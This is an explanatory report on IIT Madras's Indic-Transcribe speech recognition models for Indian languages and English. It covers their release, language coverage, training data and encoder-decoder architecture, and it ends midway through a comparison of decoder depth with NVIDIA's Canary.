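# Indic-Transcribe: IIT Madras's Speech Recognition Model for 26 Indian Languages and English

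## What was released, by whom, and what problem it addresses

Indic-Transcribe is a pair of automatic speech recognition (ASR) models, which turn recorded speech into text. They cover Indian languages and Indian-accented English. Bodhan AI, a centre for artificial intelligence in education, and AI4Bharat, a research lab, developed them at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public university in Chennai. One model, Core, covers 25 languages and writes each in its own script. The other, Flex, covers 27 and can also write in Latin letters or a mixture of scripts. Each model has about 1.2 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

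Mitesh Khapra, a professor at IIT Madras, introduced Indic-Transcribe in August 2026. Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026) described it on 18 August as a single model for diverse accents and "26 Indian languages and English". Bodhan AI presented it at the formal launch on 4 September as one of four models. The other three are Indic-Speak, which reads text aloud, Indic-Translate, which translates, and Indic-OCR, which extracts text from pictures of pages. *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI, AI4Bharat launches four open models for Indian languages* (Vishnukumar, 2026) reports that Indic-Transcribe covers 27 languages, Indic-Speak and Indic-OCR cover 23 each, and Indic-Translate covers 22.

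Bodhan AI dates its collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, to 5 September. The collection includes both Core and Flex. Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026) reports a second announcement of the same four models, made jointly with the American chipmaker NVIDIA a week after the launch. Press reports therefore give several dates for what is essentially one release.

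Business Standard's launch-day report, *Bodhan AI releases open-weight Indian-language AI models for education* (2026), used the term "open-weight", which is narrower than "open source". It means that other people may download the model's weights, or parameters, and run the model on their own machines under stated conditions. They do not necessarily get the training recordings or the training code. To download Core or Flex, a user has to log in to Hugging Face, share contact details and accept a licence. Users can instead send audio to Bodhan AI's hosted service, which The Week described at the launch as the second way to get access. A school system that runs its own copy of the model can keep recordings of children on its own computers.

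### The organisations

AI4Bharat, headed by Khapra, is the older of the two bodies behind the models. The lab says in *Building AI for India!* that its fields include translation, transliteration, speech recognition and speech synthesis, and that it works through open-source contributions. The Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre, which hosted a talk by Khapra in Bengaluru in September 2024, summarized the lab's mission in *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem* as bringing AI in Indian languages to parity with English.

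India's education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, launched Bodhan AI on 12 February 2026 at a conference in New Delhi, according to the Ministry of Education's *Bharat Bodhan AI Conclave 2026 kicks off at Bharat Mandapam* (2026). Its job is to build the Bharat EduAI Stack, a set of shared software components that others can use to make educational applications. V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, credited the ministry with the idea of such a centre and the decision to place it at his institute, according to a news-agency report of the same day, New Kerala's *IIT Madras & Sarvam AI Launch Bodhan AI* (2026). *ChatGPT for education?* (Sachdeva, 2026) describes Bodhan AI as a Section 8 company, India's category for non-profit companies.

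On paper, AI4Bharat brings experience with Indian-language models and datasets, and Bodhan AI builds the infrastructure for education. But the two are closely linked, because Khapra is principal investigator at both. AI4Bharat also helped create Voice of India, the collection of telephone speech on which Bodhan AI reports its main accuracy results. This connection matters when interpreting the scores, though it is not evidence that anyone biased the test.

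Bodhan AI announced its plans in February together with a third organisation, Sarvam AI, whose co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, spoke at the conference. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, presents Sarvam as a builder of AI systems specifically for India. By September, The Week and Vishnukumar were naming AI4Bharat and NVIDIA as Bodhan AI's collaborators on the four models, without mentioning Sarvam. In Bodhan AI's accuracy tables, Sarvam's speech recogniser, Saaras V3, is the closest competitor to Core.

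### One shared layer for education software

Khapra argues that releasing the models openly prevents duplicated work, because without a shared base, each institution that wants a tutoring program in Marathi or Odia has to solve speech recognition for itself. In a statement that The Week printed, he described the alternative as "one common layer that can power all Edu AI in India". He also said that Bodhan AI intends to build with other companies rather than compete with them.

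Kamakoti had explained the same idea in February by comparing it with UPI, India's shared system for mobile payments. People pay through apps such as Google Pay or PhonePe and never see UPI itself. Bodhan AI would supply the underlying system for education, and schools, state governments and startups would build apps on it. Sachdeva reports Kamakoti's example of a teacher who uses an app to record a pupil reading aloud. The app sends the recording away for processing and receives feedback on pronunciation, fluency and pauses.

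Indic-Transcribe could do part of that job. It outputs text, which a reading app could use to identify the words the pupil got through. The app would need other software to assess pronunciation and measure how long the pupil hesitated, because a plain transcript doesn't include either.

Kamakoti wanted the infrastructure ready within six months and hoped to start with four states, none of which had yet signed a formal agreement. The four models arrived a little under seven months after the February launch, close to schedule. He had also promised a large language model (the kind of general text model behind chatbots) intended to be as effective as ChatGPT, but the September release contained only four specialised tools.

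The February and September announcements both emphasize the word "sovereign", which Sachdeva defines as fully homegrown, from data to technology. The speech models do not meet that standard, since both build on Canary, a speech model from NVIDIA. The word fits better in the narrower sense that Kamakoti also used, of a service that runs on computers in India. Indian institutions can adapt the models and run them without asking a foreign company to process the audio, which is most of what a state education department would want from sovereignty.

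### One sentence in three forms

Bodhan AI demonstrates the models with a short Hindi sentence, in which the speaker reports having uploaded three files at five o'clock yesterday. The documentation page for Flex, Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-flex*, has it in three versions:

| Meaning | Native script (Devanagari throughout) | Mixed script (English words and digits in Latin characters) | Romanized (Latin characters throughout) |
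|---|---|---|---|
| I, yesterday | मैंने कल | मैंने कल | maine kal |
| at five o'clock | पांच बजे | 5 बजे | 5 baje |
| three files | तीन फाइल्स | 3 files | 3 files |
| uploaded | अपलोड कीं | upload कीं | upload kin |

A language's native script is its usual writing system, such as Devanagari for Hindi. Core produces only the first version, which spells the English words "files" and "upload" phonetically in Devanagari and keeps the numbers as words.

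Code-mixing is the use of words from two languages in one sentence. The Hindi-English variety is common enough to have its own name, Hinglish. In the example, the English word "upload" gets its tense from the Hindi verb *kin*, "did". A recogniser built for pure Hindi may transcribe "upload" as a similar-sounding Hindi word, and one that switches entirely to English will miss the Hindi verb that follows. Both models are supposed to transcribe both languages as the speaker switches between them.

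The example also shows, probably by accident, how hard it is to determine the correct transcript of a recording. Bodhan AI gives the native-script version twice on the same page, once with फाइल्स for "files", which keeps the English plural *-s*, and once with फाइलें, which has a Hindi plural ending. The two words sound different, so at most one can match a given recording, but a Hindi reader would accept either.

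### Which languages the models cover

Reports of Indic-Transcribe give counts of 25, 26 and 27 languages, which are compatible. Flex covers 27 languages, the 26 Indian languages and English that Khapra cited in August. Core covers 25, made up of 24 Indian languages and English. The confusion comes from Bodhan AI's documentation, which counts Indian-accented English among the "27 Indian languages" it advertises for Flex and the "25 Indian languages" it advertises for Core.

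| Group | Languages | Core | Flex |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indian-accented English | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled languages (22) | Written in Devanagari: Hindi, Marathi, Nepali, Sanskrit, Konkani, Maithili, Dogri, Bodo. Written in another script: Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Bengali, Assamese, Odia, Gujarati, Punjabi, Santali, Urdu. Written in either of two scripts: Kashmiri, Sindhi, Manipuri | Yes | Yes |
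| Other languages in both models | Bhojpuri, Bhili | Yes | Yes |
| Other languages in Flex only | Chhattisgarhi, Haryanvi | No | Yes |
| Total | | 25 | 27 |

The scheduled languages are the 22 listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. Being listed is a matter of official recognition and is a poor guide to how many people speak a language. The list includes Sanskrit, which hardly anyone grows up speaking, but not Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers. The 22 are the obvious minimum for a government education project, so Bodhan AI had a choice only over the other four languages.

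Sankrityayan (2026), in *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*, also lists Haryanvi and Chhattisgarhi only for Flex. However, the accuracy table in Bodhan AI's documentation for Core, *Indic-Transcribe-core*, includes a Chhattisgarhi score for Core, even though Core has no language code for Chhattisgarhi. Bodhan AI doesn't explain this, but perhaps the testers used the setting for Hindi, a closely related language. For Chhattisgarhi audio, Flex is the supported option, and using Core would be an experiment.

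Bodhan AI also classifies Bhojpuri inconsistently. One list for Flex groups it with Bhili under "extremely low-resource", meaning that very little transcribed speech exists, and another groups it with Chhattisgarhi and Haryanvi under "Hindi dialect". The language count is the same either way. The dialect label is open to dispute, since many linguists regard Bhojpuri as a separate language. Maithili, its neighbour to the east, was long treated officially as a form of Hindi before a 2003 constitutional amendment added it to the Eighth Schedule.

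### Why Indian speech is hard for machines

The first difficulty is that the languages in Flex use twelve scripts, leaving English aside and counting Bengali and Assamese writing as one script. Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and nine others use Devanagari. Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Gujarati, Odia, Punjabi and Santali each have their own script. Kashmiri and Sindhi are written in either Perso-Arabic or Devanagari, and Manipuri in either Bengali script or Meetei Mayek, so an instruction to write these three in "the native script" doesn't specify which one to use. The scheduled languages also belong to four families. Hindi is distantly related to English but has no known relation to Tamil.

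Speakers also mix these languages, and writers do not agree on how to write the result down. *Building Voice of India* (2026), by Josh Talks, the Indian media company behind the Voice of India test, gives the example of the word "doctor" in a Hindi sentence, which the same person may spell in Devanagari one day and in Latin letters the next. Josh Talks adds that people interrupt themselves, change language mid-thought and pronounce numbers in three different ways depending on formality. A model can recognize every word of such a sentence correctly and still produce text that differs from the human transcript.

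Accents vary within each language as well as between languages. To sample this variation, Josh Talks collected speech from 36,691 people in 139 regional clusters for a test of only 15 languages. The problem is worse in English, because an Indian speaker's first language affects their English vowels and rhythm. Bodhan AI says it benchmarked English on speakers from 19 states. The Mainstream's *Global AI systems face challenges understanding Indian languages and dialects* (2026) reported that several widely used global systems did badly in the first Voice of India results, released in February 2026, and that the gap between them and India-focused models was especially clear on regional languages and dialects.

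Much of this speech also has poor audio quality. A traditional telephone line discards the higher frequencies, which carry much of the difference between sounds such as *s* and *f*. Indic-Transcribe works on audio with 16,000 samples per second. Software can convert a call recorded at half that rate, but it cannot restore the lost frequencies. Bodhan AI says it trained the models to handle background noise in places like crowded markets and call-centre floors. It also says that overlapping voices, distant microphones and very noisy recordings still make the transcripts worse, and that both models expect one speaker at a time.

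Recognisers that do well on clean studio recordings can fail under such conditions. *Building Voice of India* makes this criticism of older tests in general. *Vividh-ASR* is a benchmark that sorts Hindi and Malayalam recordings by how difficult the sound is. On it, even models with 1.5 billion parameters and thousands of hours of Hindi training data showed a wide performance gap between studio and real-world speech, which more clean recordings would not have closed.

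For most Indian languages, though, even tidy recordings are scarce. A speech recogniser normally learns from audio that people have transcribed. Hindi has thousands of hours of it, but Bhili has very little, and Bodhan AI warns that its results for Bhili are weaker. Even less is available for languages outside Flex. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports that India has more than 700 languages and thousands of dialects. It presents a recogniser for 65 languages and dialects, many of which had no publicly available system.

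## The speech the models were trained on

Sankrityayan reports that Bodhan AI trained Indic-Transcribe on 1.3 million hours of audio, or about 148 years. The audio includes three kinds of speech. Weakly supervised speech is real speech with a transcript from an inexpensive but error-prone source, such as subtitles or another speech recogniser. Synthetic speech is a computer voice reading text aloud. Human-labelled speech has a transcript that a person made or checked by listening.

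Sankrityayan does not say how many hours belong to each of the three types, but public datasets allow a rough estimate. *INDICVOICES* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 earlier speech datasets for Indian languages, whose transcribed parts add up to about 14,000 hours. *RESPIN-S1.0* adds more than 10,000 hours of people reading sentences aloud in dialects of nine languages. AI4Bharat's collection had 11,200 transcribed hours in December 2025, according to its Hugging Face page, *IndicVoices*. Even if Bodhan AI used all of this speech, it would make up less than 3% of the 1.3 million hours. Bodhan AI may also hold unpublished transcripts, but most of the total is almost certainly weakly labelled or synthetic.

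Training sets of this size are no longer unusual in India. *Gnani.ai launches multilingual speech model Vachana STT as India pushes sovereign AI* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that Vachana STT, a rival recogniser, was trained on more than 1 million hours of speech.

### Weak labels

Bodhan AI does not explain in its Core documentation how it made its weak labels. Developers usually start with recordings that come with some text, such as subtitled videos, and use software to line up the text with the sound and cut both into short pieces. Where there is no text, they run an existing recogniser over the audio and use its output as the transcript.

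Many of these pairs are wrong, so the next step is to filter them. A program can reject a clip if the text has more words than anyone could speak in the length of the clip, if the language is not the expected one, or if two recognisers disagree about the words. The team trains a model on the remaining clips. If that model is better than the first recogniser, the team can use it to label the audio again.

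AI4Bharat has done something similar before. Its Shrutilipi dataset has more than 6,400 hours of All India Radio news bulletins in 12 languages, according to AIKosh, the Indian government's catalogue of AI datasets. AI4Bharat built it from long recordings and PDFs of the scripts. These were hard to match because the software that read the PDFs made mistakes, some of the printed text was never spoken, and some of the speech was missing from the scripts. AI4Bharat adapted the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It finds the best overall match between two sequences while allowing gaps in either, so a missing sentence does not misalign everything after it.

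Twenty-one people checked the quality of the result. When AI4Bharat added Shrutilipi to the training data of an earlier family of models, their word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) fell by an average of 5.8% in seven languages. Shrutilipi also makes up nearly half of the 14,000 hours in the estimate above, so people have transcribed less speech by hand than that figure suggests.

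Weak labels have two drawbacks that adding more of them doesn't fix. First, a new model can learn the mistakes of the recogniser that labelled its data. If the older system mistranscribes English words in Hindi sentences, thousands of clips will train the new model to do the same. Second, filtering removes difficult speech more often than easy speech, because transcripts from different recognisers are most likely to differ on noisy, accented or code-mixed recordings. These recordings are the most important training data for a model used in Indian markets and call centres.

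### Synthetic speech

Synthetic speech is generated from written text. If a recogniser for farmers keeps missing the name of a pesticide, its developers can write a few hundred sentences containing the name, have a text-to-speech system read them in different voices, and add traffic noise or the muffled quality of a phone line. They can do the same for sentences that mix Hindi and English, which are common in conversation but rare in news bulletins. *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* describes another use. Its 44,000-hour speech translation dataset, BhasaAnuvaad, combines existing collections and audio from the web with synthetic data that imitates the hesitations and false starts of real speakers.

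Synthetic speech suits a model like Flex particularly well because the developers know the sentence before the computer voice reads it. They can write it in native, mixed and romanized form and use the same recording for all three. Bodhan AI advertises "deep vocabulary" in education, agriculture and healthcare, which is the sort of vocabulary synthetic speech can supply, but it does not attribute this to synthetic speech in its documentation for Core.

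The transcript is correct only if the computer voice read the text it was given. AIKosh also lists IndicSynth, a dataset with more than 4,000 hours of synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages. Its creators do not guarantee that the audio matches the text and strongly recommend having proficient native speakers check it before using it for speech recognition.

Bodhan AI's test of its text-to-speech model, Indic-Speak, gives some idea of how often such errors occur. As Sankrityayan describes it, Indic-Speak produced 30,000 readings of 15,000 code-mixed sentences in 10 languages. A speech recogniser transcribed the readings, and a language model judged how well each one preserved the content. About 93% got the top score of five, and 0.7%, or roughly 210 readings, scored two or less. Developers could use the same check to remove bad training clips, but it would miss any error that the recogniser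 corrected. Bodhan AI also had no such scores for the other 12 languages that Indic-Speak covers. The test does not show that Bodhan AI used Indic-Speak to train Indic-Transcribe.

Lack of variety in synthetic speech is a harder problem than misreadings. Indic-Speak has 45 voices, while AI4Bharat has recorded about 51,000 people for IndicVoices. Adding noise and echo can make a synthetic clip sound as if it came from a street, but the speaker won't mumble or change their mind halfway through unless somebody planned it. Better synthetic voices also depend on real recordings. AIKosh lists IndicVoices-R, which has more than 1,700 hours of spontaneous speech from over 10,000 people, with background noise removed, for training text-to-speech models.

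### How AI4Bharat collected IndicVoices

Javed and colleagues used the slower method to build IndicVoices. By the time of their 2024 paper, they had collected 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts, covering all 22 scheduled languages. About 74% of it was unprepared answers to questions, 17% was conversation and 9% was reading aloud. The work took 1,893 people, including local organisers, transcribers and language experts.

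Much of the preparation went into getting participants to talk. Broad prompts such as "talk about politics" did not work well, so the team wrote about 2,500 narrower questions with the help of journalists. When almost everyone in Madurai named the same temple as a local landmark, the team added hints to encourage other answers. Participants also spoke instructions for digital payments and grocery orders, and pairs of them acted out scenes such as bargaining in a shop. They held these conversations over a telephone service that recorded 8,000 samples per second, so part of IndicVoices has the limited sound quality of ordinary phone calls.

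In each district, coordinators explained the purpose of the project, obtained consent and helped participants install a recording app on their own phones, so the recordings came from a wide range of microphones. The aim was to collect at least 20 minutes of good audio from each person, which took one to four hours. Participants received about half a day's local wage and could skip any task that made them uncomfortable. The institute's ethics committee had approved the procedure.

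Some people registered under several names, and some let others record in their place. To catch this, the team began asking participants to confirm their details in a short video or, if they preferred, a live call. Only women on the quality-control team could watch the videos, and they deleted them after checking. Reviewers also listened to every recording, checked it against a list of 23 possible faults, and rejected it if nobody could have transcribed it.

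The transcribers produced two transcripts of each recording. The first follows the sounds as spoken, and the second uses standard textbook forms, like "gonna" and "going to" in English. One person wrote the first transcript, another checked it, and a more experienced reviewer checked it again and oversaw the standard version. A recogniser learns whichever convention its training transcripts follow, but Bodhan AI does not state in its documentation for Core which one it chose.

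### How much of the total IndicVoices could be

Only 1,639 of the 7,348 hours had transcripts when the paper came out. AI4Bharat has kept recording and transcribing since then. An April 2025 version of AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* has more than twice as much audio as the paper, and the AI4Bharat figures for December 2025 are more than three times as high:

| | 2024 paper | April 2025 | December 2025 |
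|---|---|---|---|
| Hours recorded | 7,348 | 16,347 | 23,700 |
| Hours transcribed | 1,639 | 7,256 | 11,200 |
| Speakers | 16,237 | about 25,000 | about 51,000 |
| Districts | 145 | 308 | more than 400 |
| Transcribed hours as a share of 1.3 million | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0.86% |

Bodhan AI's documentation for Core does not mention IndicVoices, one of the largest collections of transcribed Indian speech. The developers probably used it, because AI4Bharat owns the collection and helped build the models. The licence also allows competitors to use it commercially, and Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam AI co-wrote the IndicVoices paper. IndicVoices alone is therefore unlikely to explain an advantage over Sarvam's recogniser.

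A share below 1% can still have a large effect. Javed and colleagues trained IndicASR, a small recogniser with 130 million parameters (about a ninth as many as Core), on IndicVoices alone. They tested it on IndicVoices speakers who were not in the training data. In Hindi, its word error rate was 15.0%, compared with 20.5% for Google's USM and 34.0% for OpenAI's Whisper. In Malayalam, it was 40.5%, compared with 78.2% for USM and 148.6% for Whisper. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) The test favoured IndicASR because it was trained on recordings made with the same app and the same kinds of prompts. Still, it beat much larger systems after training on a few dozen hours of transcribed everyday speech per language.

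This is why developers often save human transcripts for the end of training. The last material a model trains on tends to strongly influence how it writes. A team can first teach the model a wide range of voices and words with weakly labelled audio, then finish with a smaller set of careful transcripts that correct its spelling and its handling of mixed sentences. Pulikodan and colleagues also trained SraVaani in stages, starting with 31,255 hours of audio without transcripts, from which the model learned patterns of sound. Indic-Transcribe had less need of such a stage because NVIDIA had already trained its encoder, the part that processes sound. Bodhan AI's documentation for Core does not give the order in which it used its three kinds of data.

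In the smallest languages, human transcripts matter from the beginning. Weak labelling needs either recordings with text or a working speech recogniser, and synthetic speech needs a good text-to-speech system. A language such as Bhili has little of any of these, so someone has to record speakers and transcribe what they say.

### What outsiders cannot check

Neither Sankrityayan's report nor Bodhan AI's documentation for Core gives the number of hours per language. In an earlier version of that documentation, Bodhan AI named Kashmiri, Maithili, Sanskrit, Bodo and Bhili as the languages with the least training data and the highest error rates, but the released version omits this.

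Two of these languages, Bodo and Maithili, are surprising because the 2024 version of IndicVoices had 100 hours of transcribed training speech for each, as much as for Tamil or Bengali and more than the 65 hours for Hindi. If Bodhan AI used IndicVoices, the shortage in these two languages is probably in the weakly labelled and synthetic material. Collecting speech district by district can even out the differences between languages, but broadcasts and the web have more audio in the larger ones.

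A breakdown of hours by language would let outsiders begin to separate a shortage of data from the difficulty of a language, though it would not explain every score. IndicASR had a lower error rate in Gujarati after 15 hours of training speech (21.4%) than in Tamil after 100 (31.2%). The proportion of synthetic speech would be just as useful to know. The *Vividh-ASR* results suggest that a large total is weak evidence that a model will cope with a crowded market. Its performance there depends on how many of the hours were recorded in similar places.

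The sources of the audio also matter for the accuracy scores, because a recogniser has an unfair advantage on a test if it was trained on the same recordings or speakers. Javed and colleagues kept the speakers in their test out of their training data for this reason. Bodhan AI may well have done the same with Voice of India, and there is no evidence of an overlap, but outsiders can't confirm this without a list of sources.

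Consent is equally hard to check. The IndicVoices participants agreed to be recorded and were paid. People who phone in to a radio programme or appear in somebody else's video have usually not agreed to let their voices train a speech recogniser, even if the recording's owner has given permission. The Week's *New multi lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education* (2026) reports that Bodhan AI's systems will anonymise data and follow national rules on education data, but these commitments cover the service that schools will use, not the people whose voices trained the models. Bodhan AI's documentation for Core also omits the speakers' ages. Children's voices are higher than adults' and their speech is less regular, so a school wanting to use the model for reading practice would have to test it on its own pupils.

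## How the model turns sound into text

Core and Flex each have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder uses them to write text one token at a time, where a token is usually a piece of a word. Both models take this design from Canary-1b-v2, an NVIDIA model for 25 European languages that Bodhan AI names as their base.

Both models process up to 30 seconds of audio at once, so a 30-second clip shows every stage at its maximum size. The figures below come from an outside developer's unofficial conversion of Bodhan AI's Flex for Apple computers, made in September 2026. They should also apply to Core, because Bodhan AI publishes the same dimensions for both models.

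| Stage | What the model has at this point | Time covered by one step |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 480,000 samples | 0.0625 milliseconds |
| Spectrogram | 3,001 frames of 128 numbers | 10 milliseconds |
| Encoder output | 376 vectors of 1,024 numbers | 80 milliseconds |
| Decoder output | 7,152 scores for each token it writes | No fixed length |

### From recording to spectrogram

The models take one channel of audio at 16,000 samples per second. Each sample is one measurement of the sound wave. A sample on its own gives almost no information about what the person said, because even a short vowel is a pattern spread over hundreds of samples.

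Software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. It takes a reading, called a frame, every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), which gives 3,000 frames plus one extra at the end. Each frame has 128 frequency bands, narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The software then rescales the values within each recording so that quiet and loud speakers produce similar numbers.

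In a telephone recording, which lacks frequencies above about 4,000 hertz, roughly the top quarter of the 128 bands will be almost empty.

### From 3,001 frames to 376 vectors

The encoder is a FastConformer, a faster version of an earlier speech encoder called the Conformer. *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at NVIDIA redesigned the Conformer. The encoder first shortens the sequence with three layers of convolution.

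A convolution slides a small set of learned weights along a sequence and calculates a weighted sum at each position. It responds to a local pattern, such as the burst of noise in a *t*, anywhere in the recording. Each of the three layers moves two positions at a time, halving the length from 3,001 frames to 1,501, then 751, then 376. The decoder receives 12.5 vectors per second of audio, each covering 80 milliseconds.

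The encoder's output contains about as many numbers as the spectrogram (385,024 compared with 384,128), arranged in fewer but longer lists. Having fewer lists reduces the work in the next stage, self-attention, which compares every vector with every other. With 376 vectors, it makes about 141,000 comparisons; with 3,001, it would make 9 million. The original Conformer shortened the sequence only fourfold, which would leave 751 vectors and require four times as many comparisons as FastConformer makes.

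To check whether the coarser steps hurt accuracy, Rekesh and colleagues made their changes one by one to a 115-million-parameter Conformer trained on English audiobooks. The extra halving raised the encoder's speed from 169 to 303 clips per second on one graphics processor. Three simplifications to the convolutions then raised it to 467, 2.8 times the original speed. The word error rate went from 5.19% to 4.99%, so the faster encoder was no less accurate. But people read audiobooks slowly and clearly, so this test doesn't show whether 80-millisecond steps are fine enough for rapid conversation in Tamil or Telugu.

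Earlier designs stopped at 40 milliseconds partly because a common training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), requires more vectors than output tokens. Fast speech can fail to meet this requirement if the tokens are single letters. Canary's decoder has no such restriction and can write as many tokens as the transcript requires from 376 vectors.

### Inside the encoder

After the shortening, the vectors pass through 32 layers with the same structure but different learned weights. Each layer contains a self-attention module, a convolution module, and feed-forward networks, which transform each vector separately. Each module adds its result to its input, so the layers refine the vectors gradually.

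The convolution modules handle neighbouring sounds by combining nine consecutive vectors, which cover 720 milliseconds, long enough for a short word. Rekesh and colleagues reduced the number of vectors to nine from 31 in the original Conformer.

Self-attention handles connections across the whole clip. From every vector, the module calculates three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys to decide how much of each value to use. The formula is:

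**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values. QKᵀ multiplies each query by each key, which gives a high score where the two are similar. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the weights by V then gives a weighted average of the values.

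Here d is the number of values in each query and key. Core and Flex split their 1,024 numbers among eight heads, which are separate copies of the calculation with their own weights, so d is 128. Scores tend to grow as d increases, and dividing them by √128, about 11.3, keeps softmax from putting nearly all the weight on a single vector. The basic formula doesn't account for order, so the FastConformer adds a term for how far apart two vectors are in the sequence.

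Each layer has eight heads, which can find eight kinds of connection. One head might link a mumbled vowel to a clearer example from the same speaker 15 seconds later, and another might detect the steady hum of a fan. These roles develop in training without anyone programming them, and people who examine the weights afterwards can't always tell what a head does.

*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team also tried a newer type of encoder, nGPT, while developing Canary-1b-v2. nGPT made good use of very large amounts of data, but FastConformer did better after fine-tuning, a final round of training on a smaller and cleaner set. This is useful when another team plans to adapt the model.

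### From vectors to words

The decoder is a 24-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Each layer applies self-attention to the tokens written so far, then cross-attention, which connects the text to the audio, and finally a feed-forward network.

Cross-attention uses the same formula, but the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the encoder's 376 vectors. Suppose the decoder has written *maine kal 5 baje 3 files*, the romanized start of the sentence about the three uploaded files. It compares its current query with all 376 keys, and the largest weights should fall on the few vectors that cover the next word, "upload". The weighted average of the values supplies the sound of that word, while self-attention supplies the context. Because a number and "files" have just come up, "upload" is more likely than a Hindi word that sounds similar.

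After its last layer, the decoder scores each of its 7,152 possible tokens. In the simplest method, the software adds the highest-scoring token to the text and runs the decoder again, repeating this until the decoder produces a token that marks the end. The decoder therefore runs once for every token, while the encoder runs only once per clip.

Relying on context helps a decoder with unclear audio, but it can also lead it to write plausible words that nobody said, often during silence or music. Sekoyan and colleagues tried to prevent this in Canary by adding 36,000 hours of non-speech audio, paired with empty transcripts, to its training data. According to NVIDIA's *Canary 1B v2*, the finished model still produced about 135 characters per minute on 48 hours of audio from MUSAN, a collection that includes music and noise. Bodhan AI replaced Canary's decoder and does not say whether it trained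 the new one on silence, so it is worth testing the model for invented text before transcribing a classroom with long pauses.

Cross-attention also roughly indicates when each word was spoken, because the largest weights usually fall on the matching part of the recording. Sekoyan and colleagues warn that the weights can jump back and forth in time, and they use a separate alignment program to get Canary's timestamps. Bodhan AI doesn't list timestamps among the outputs of Core or Flex.

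### How task tokens work

Before the decoder produces its first word, the software gives it a short prompt of special tokens. These tokens specify settings such as the language and, in Flex, the script.

Canary introduced the format, which Hugging Face's *Canary* (2026) lists as nine tokens in a fixed order. Two mark the start, and one is for the speaker's emotion, which stays undefined. The next two give the language of the speech and the language of the text. Canary transcribes if these are the same and translates if they differ. The last four tokens control punctuation, the conversion of spoken numbers into digits, timestamps and speaker labels.

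The unofficial conversion of Bodhan AI's Flex includes the model's ten-token prompt for Hindi. The first two tokens have the same numbers as Canary's start tokens. The fourth and fifth are identical, as expected when the speech and the text are both in Hindi. To get romanized text, the software changes only the eighth token, from number 11 to 10.

The eighth position in Canary's order is the timestamp setting. Bodhan AI seems to have reused this setting, which it didn't need for timestamps, to choose the script. This is an inference from the positions, since Bodhan AI does not explain its prompt, and the tenth token has no equivalent in Hugging Face's list.

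The decoder learns to follow task tokens during training, without a separate program for each language or script. Like every other token, a task token corresponds to a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each training transcript comes after the tokens that describe it, so the decoder learns which kind of text tends to follow which prompt. At every later step, self-attention can draw on both the prompt and the words written so far. The prompt strongly influences the output but doesn't guarantee it, so a decoder can in principle drift into the wrong script halfway through a sentence.

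### A vocabulary of 7,152 tokens

Bodhan AI divides the vocabulary into 1,152 special tokens and 6,000 multilingual word pieces. The special tokens are probably inherited from Canary, which has 1,162 according to Sekoyan and colleagues, including many placeholders. Few of the 1,152 can be in regular use, because marking 27 languages and a handful of settings doesn't take a thousand tokens.

Developers choose the word pieces with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method that starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often. For example, Hindi sentences often end in है ("is"), which computers store as two characters, ह and the vowel sign ै. BPE would join those two early. The process stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. Common words end up as one token, while rare words remain in several pieces.

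Earlier Canary models instead gave each language its own set of pieces. Sekoyan and colleagues found that a single shared vocabulary gave much better results in otherwise identical tests. A shared vocabulary also lets the decoder change language mid-sentence, which is essential for Hinglish.

They also tried vocabularies of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, special tokens included, and found that larger ones consistently worked better. Canary-1b-v2 uses the largest, which leaves about 15,200 pieces for languages written in Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters. Bodhan AI chose a smaller vocabulary, with 6,000 pieces for twelve Indian scripts and Latin, and gives no reason. A smaller vocabulary breaks words into more pieces, so the decoder needs more steps to write the same sentence. But each piece appears more often in the training data, which may help languages that have little of it.

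Bodhan AI also states that it disabled byte fallback, which lets a model write characters that are missing from its vocabulary. Computers store text as bytes, and a Devanagari character takes three in the standard encoding. Byte fallback adds a token for each of the 256 possible bytes to the vocabulary, so the decoder can spell out any character. Without it, Core and Flex can write only the characters in their 6,000 pieces. If a training transcript contains any other character, the software replaces it with an "unknown" token, and the model never learns to write it.

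This matters less for speech recognition than for a chatbot, because symbols such as emoji aren't spoken. The characters most likely to be missing are rare letters and signs, such as the accent marks of Vedic Sanskrit. Never writing separate bytes also has a small advantage, because the decoder cannot leave a character half finished, which would appear on screen as a question mark or a box. The unofficial conversion includes the complete list of pieces, so developers can check whether it contains a character they need. Adding a language with its own script, such as Lepcha in Sikkim, would require extending the vocabulary first.

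### Why the decoder is deeper than Canary's

The encoder and decoder have the same width as Canary's decoder, but Bodhan AI tripled the number of decoder layers.

| | Canary-1b-v2 | Core and Flex |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 32 | 32 |
| Decoder layers | 8 | 24 |
| Decoder width | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Decoder attention heads | 8 | 8 |
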